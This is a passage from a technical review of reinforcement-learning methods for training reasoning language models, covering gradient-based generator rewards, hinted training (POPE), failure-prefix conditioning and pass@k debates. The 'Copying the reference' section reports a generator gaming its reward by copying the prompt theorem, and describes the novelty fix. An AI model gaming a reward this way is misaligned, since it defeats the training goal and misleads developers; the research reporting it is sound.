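*CompassPlay* also includes a comparison with a reimplementation of SOAR, which had no public code. The reimplementation used 109 GPU-hours for 20 rounds, compared with 95 for a full CompassPlay run, and the trained model scored lower than the starting model on both coding and maths. The comparison gives a fair idea of how much compute SOAR uses, but it is a poor test of SOAR's quality because it was a single run with five departures from the original method and a tenth of the maximum number of rounds. In one of Sundaram and colleagues' own SOAR runs, the reward didn't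 reach the threshold for keeping an improved solver until about round 27.

### Copying the reference

A second experiment used the 3,323 Lean theorems from Bailey and colleagues' work. There were no outside proofs to use as a reference, so CompassPlay gave the generator a theorem that the solver had already proved and used the gradient of that proof instead. The generator could then get a nearly perfect cosine by repeating the theorem. By round 75, 96% of its eligible theorems were close copies of the one in the prompt. An earlier check found that 77.5% were identical except for theorem and variable names.

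The fix was to multiply the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens the two theorems share divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy has a J of 1, so it gets zero reward. With this novelty factor, close copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 on.

After 150 rounds, the solver trained with CompassPlay had proved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. CompassPlay reached 2,010 with 40% fewer GPU-hours, but the final gap is small and each method was run only once. When progress is slow, a small lead can look like a large saving in compute. The novelty factor alone did worse than the difficulty reward, so the cosine seems to have contributed something.

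A generator that can see the problems that determine its reward may copy them. In early trials of SOAR, generators also tended to copy example questions from their prompts, so Sundaram and colleagues left such examples out.

### The price of measuring progress

A SOAR run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, for a model with only 3 billion parameters. Sundaram and colleagues tested whether direct training on the target problems could match SOAR if given more computation. Four times as many attempts per problem raised pass@32 on MATH from 9.6% to 12.4%, well short of SOAR's 18.9%. But an ordinary run took about 96 GPU-hours, so four times that is only about a quarter of what SOAR used. Longer direct training is unlikely to close the gap, since accuracy on the test problems eventually fell.

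Gradient methods add much less overhead. CompassPlay lengthened each step by 37%, and Yang and colleagues put the extra computation for their selection method at about 65%. Both also need space to store and compare gradients for all of the solver's parameters, which computing a pass rate doesn't require.

All these methods need target problems with reliable answers, and CompassPlay's coding version also needs worked solutions. The set of target problems can be small. On Countdown, Yang and colleagues' solver reached 32.7% with ten and 34.0% with 100. Training directly on such a small set is a poor substitute. When Yang and colleagues did this with one year's competition problems, the solver improved on those but not on the test problems from other years.

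The target problems also have to represent the abilities the developer wants. Yang and colleagues warn that a poorly matched set would steer training towards the wrong problems. It is unclear how close the match must be, since CompassPlay's 32 maths problems were enough to improve coding as well. A developer who wants broad improvement still has to decide which abilities the target problems should cover, a choice that a difficulty reward doesn't require.

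## Using problems the model never or always solves

Filters based on pass rates discard problems that the solver always fails or always solves. SOAR instead generated easier problems as stepping stones, which helped a solver with problems it had always failed. A developer can also keep the original problem and change how the solver starts on it.

Discarding the problems a model never solves can remove much of the training set. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-Math-17k, a common training set, and it failed every attempt on more than half of them. These problems are the best record of what the model can't yet do, and ordinary training doesn't reliably teach the model to solve them. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a smaller model failed all 64 attempts on about 7% of 2,000 competition problems, and most of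 those problems contributed nothing throughout training.

A problem's pass rate also depends on the starting point, any hints and the number of attempts, so developers can change it. Lu and colleagues took 98 maths problems with a measured pass rate of zero and gave the solver help based on verified solutions, such as a simpler subproblem that needs the same step. The solver then got 78 of the 98 right at least once, and its average accuracy on them rose to 46.9%.

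### Starting from part of a solution

Solving a problem with help is only useful if the solver later manages without it. POPE, short for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, trains for both:

1. Collect problems that the solver fails in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Each needs a written solution, for example by a person.
2. Cut the solution off at several evenly spaced points, and find the shortest opening from which the solver succeeds at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
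3. Make a second version of the problem that includes this opening and tells the solver to continue from it.
4. Train on equal numbers of the two versions with ordinary reinforcement learning. The opening is part of the question, so the solver never trains to imitate it.

Qu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 256 hard problems. Some runs also included easier problems, which the starting model solved about 30% of the time. The table shows accuracy without hints. HMMT is a separate maths competition.

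| Training problems | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, at least one success in 16 | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

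The skill carried over to the bare problems. But the hard problems in the table are the ones the solver trained on, so it may have memorised some answers. On HMMT, POPE added 6.8 points when the solver trained only on hard problems, 0.9 points when the training set also included 256 easy problems, and 3.4 points when it included 1,000.

Ordinary training on the hard problems alone also worked surprisingly well because, as with SOAR's target problems, their pass rates weren't really zero. When Qu and colleagues measured again, the starting model averaged 0.57% on them. Training the solver to imitate the full written solutions worked much worse than either method, leaving it at 2.0% on the hard problems and lowering its HMMT score to 24.5%.

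Qu and colleagues attribute the carry-over to reasoning models' tendency to revisit earlier steps. While learning to finish a solution from the given opening, the solver often restates or rechecks earlier steps, so it also practises continuing from points it could have reached by itself. Without the opening, it then only has to get near one of those points. To test this, they told the solver not to repeat or refer to anything in the opening. It solved more problems with the opening and fewer without it, as the explanation predicts.

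Other methods vary the hint. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving a large model partial reasoning sketches during training and revealing less as the model improved. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model writes each hint from the reference solution and one of the solver's wrong attempts. The second model's training favours hints that lead to answers the solver could plausibly have written without them, a condition close to the one Qu and colleagues identified.

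### Why easy problems can hold back hard ones

Adding 1,000 easy problems cut single-attempt accuracy on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to an effect that earlier reinforcement learning research called ray interference. Training tends to further improve the solver on problems where it already earns rewards, which can slow or stop progress on other problems because the solver uses the same parameters for all of them.

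A problem with a 30% solve rate gives mixed results in 94% of groups of eight attempts, compared with only 4.5% for a problem with a 0.57% solve rate. The easier problem's learnability is 0.21 and the harder one's is 0.0057. If μ₊ − μ₋ is equally long for both, the formula for one problem's effect on another implies that a slight conflict is enough for a step on the easier problem to cancel the gain from a step on the harder one. The cosine between the two vectors only has to be below about −0.03.

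Qu and colleagues also trained a solver on one hard problem, either alone or with a second problem. On the hard problem alone, the solver got no reward until it succeeded once by luck, and then it learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem greatly delayed this. Adding a closely related problem of the same difficulty instead worked better, but adding the hinted version of the hard problem worked best.

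Easy problems can also help a model learn to solve hard ones. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each. Its success rate started at zero and stayed there under four training algorithms, three of which had features meant to help when rewards are scarce. When half of the training problems were networks with five branches of five nodes each, the model eventually learned to solve the large ones too, using ordinary training.

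The choice of easy problems mattered. When the networks had only two branches, the solver learned to explore two and then guess. When each branch had two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. The five-by-five networks required the same search procedure as the large ones, whereas Qu and colleagues chose their easy maths problems by pass rate. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement between the two papers.

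### Taking more attempts

A developer without solutions or suitable easier problems can sample more attempts. Suppose a problem has a pass rate of 0.001. A group of eight attempts contains a success 0.8% of the time, and a group of 1,000 contains one 63% of the time. But 125 groups of eight, which also total 1,000 attempts, have the same 63% chance of including a success. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average update hardly depends on group size either. Larger groups make each update less noisy, but they don't reduce the average number of attempts needed per success.

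A hint can make a problem that the model almost never solves useful for training. If the hint raises the pass rate to 0.1, a group of eight attempts gives mixed results 57% of the time, so getting one useful group takes about 14 attempts on average instead of about 1,000. However, what the model learns with the hint may not carry over to attempts without it.

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) increased the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had levelled off after 3,000 updates. Another 134 hours of training with 16 attempts raised its maths score from 61.7 to 62.0, while 123 hours with 512 attempts raised it to 62.9. With 512 attempts, the share of samples that passed the filter for mixed results rose from 41% to 62%, and generation was twice as fast because large batches use the hardware better. Neither setting gave consistent gains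 on a few benchmarks, and the paper suggests that 512 attempts may be too few for some of the harder problems. The training set was a general mixture, so the experiment doesn't isolate problems that the model had never solved.

Researchers disagree about where extra attempts should go. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps the average number of attempts per problem fixed but varies the number with difficulty, on the grounds that hard problems need more exploration. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* skips problems whose trial attempts show little variation.

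A solver can also learn from a group in which every attempt fails. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, compared failed attempts at problems the solver soon went on to solve with failed attempts at problems that stayed unsolved. In failed attempts at the soon-solved problems, more of the solver's uncertainty about the next token came in the first fifth of the answer. Their method penalises these failures more heavily, on the theory that the solver is easiest to redirect where it is still uncertain. They report gains in pass@256 of 10.0 and 6.6 points on two AIME competitions, or about three and two more problems solved out of 30.

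### Starting from a wrong turn

Problems that the solver nearly always gets right have the opposite difficulty, since its mistakes are too rare to learn from. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) make the mistakes more common by starting the solver partway into one. (Self-play SWE-RL turns failed repairs into new bugs for a similar reason.)

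Kim and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B 128 attempts at each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The model solved 2,455 problems every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times. If it solves a problem 126 times out of 128, a training group of 16 attempts would contain a mistake only 22% of the time. For each of the 2,147 problems, they took one wrong attempt, cut it off after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, and had the model continue 32 times from each cut. They kept the partial attempt from which the model reached the right answer closest to half the time. The model then trained on continuing from that partial attempt, and earned a reward only if it reached the right answer.

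| Training problems | Average on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly always solved | 40.7% |
| The same 2,147, starting from wrong openings | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems solved about half the time | 44.0% |

The wrong openings made almost worthless problems about as useful as new medium-difficulty problems from a harder collection. The half-point lead over the new problems isn't meaningful. It shrinks to 0.1 points when the new problems get a longer answer limit, and to 0.3 when the wrong opening counts towards the original limit. With both changes, the new problems lead by 0.1. Exact difficulty mattered little here too. Aiming for recovery rates of 25% and 75% gave scores of 44.2% and 43.9% respectively, and cutting every wrong attempt off halfway, without measuring the recovery rate, gave 44.3%.

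The solver did become better at recovering from a wrong start. Given the first 30% of a wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the starting model and 16.9 for the model trained on new problems. But a solver that has learned to distrust its early steps will sometimes abandon sound ones, and this one also made less use of good openings. The first 30% of a correct answer raised its accuracy by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the starting model.

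When progress stopped, a second round with new mistakes raised the average from 44.5% to 45.0%. Adding the 2,898 less reliably solved MATH problems to the first round lowered the average to 42.3%, for reasons that Kim and colleagues don't fully understand. Finding the mistakes and testing the cuts took about 5.3 billion tokens, although they estimate that more selective sampling would need only 0.75 billion. The method also can't use the 2,455 problems on which the solver made no mistakes. These results come from one small model and one subject, and new problems are easiest to find for a small model.

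### New ability or easier access to old ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The usual test gives the model many attempts at each problem before and after training and compares the results. If the trained model solves more problems than the original with one attempt at each but not with 256, training has probably made it more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems.

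Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, credit this finding to Yue and colleagues (2025) and obtain a similar result. Ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models and three maths benchmarks.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training, token by token. Training had raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the untrained model write the answers and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The untrained model could evidently do most of the reasoning. But making it favour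 its own most probable answers more strongly gave no consistent gain on AIME, so it still needed the few choices the trained model had learned.

Training can also make some solutions harder to reach. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied this using Countdown, where a program can list every solution. Between updates 50 and 275, a model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 5% to 29%, while its pass@256 fell from 60% to 39%. For routes the model had largely stopped trying, supplying the first number and operation raised the completion rate from 1.8% to 21.2%. Its pass@256 was still higher at the end of the run than before training, when it was 23%, partly because the untrained model rarely used the required format.

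The best evidence for new ability comes from artificial tasks, where researchers can control what the model has seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model that had learned the basic rules of an invented grammar solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model at first solved none of a family of programming tasks. Giving it partial credit for each test passed raised its success rate above zero, but the rate stayed below 1%. Training it for full success then raised the rate suddenly, and the model eventually solved nearly all of the tasks.

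These models built new procedures from skills they already had. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that models need the component skills first. Models that had them learned combinations that the starting model didn't match even with many attempts. Without them, reinforcement learning only amplified what the model could already do, and the starting model caught up within 32 attempts.

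*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only if the original training had covered the task thinly and the new problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Standard maths benchmarks don't meet the first condition, which would explain why studies that use them mostly find that reinforcement learning makes existing abilities easier to access. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments used artificial tasks, so they don't establish how often both conditions hold for large models in practice.

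Outside help makes a model more likely to gain new abilities, but it also makes those gains harder to attribute to reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues trained models to imitate a few of a teacher's solutions to problems near or beyond the models' reach, then applied reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average. The models solved 226 of the 538 problems they had previously failed in all 256 attempts, and no longer solved 38 that they had solved before. Some of the 226 may have been solved by luck in the second set of attempts, and the teacher may have supplied the missing ideas.

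POPE's results fit either view. If every hard problem had the starting model's average pass rate of 0.57%, that model would solve 77% of them in 256 attempts, well above the 42.5% that the trained model solved in 16. The figure would be lower if pass rates varied between problems, and Qu and colleagues don't report pass@256 for either model. Failure-prefix conditioning looks more like easier access, because the starting model already recovered 38% of the time when given the first 30% of a wrong answer, and training raised this to 47%.
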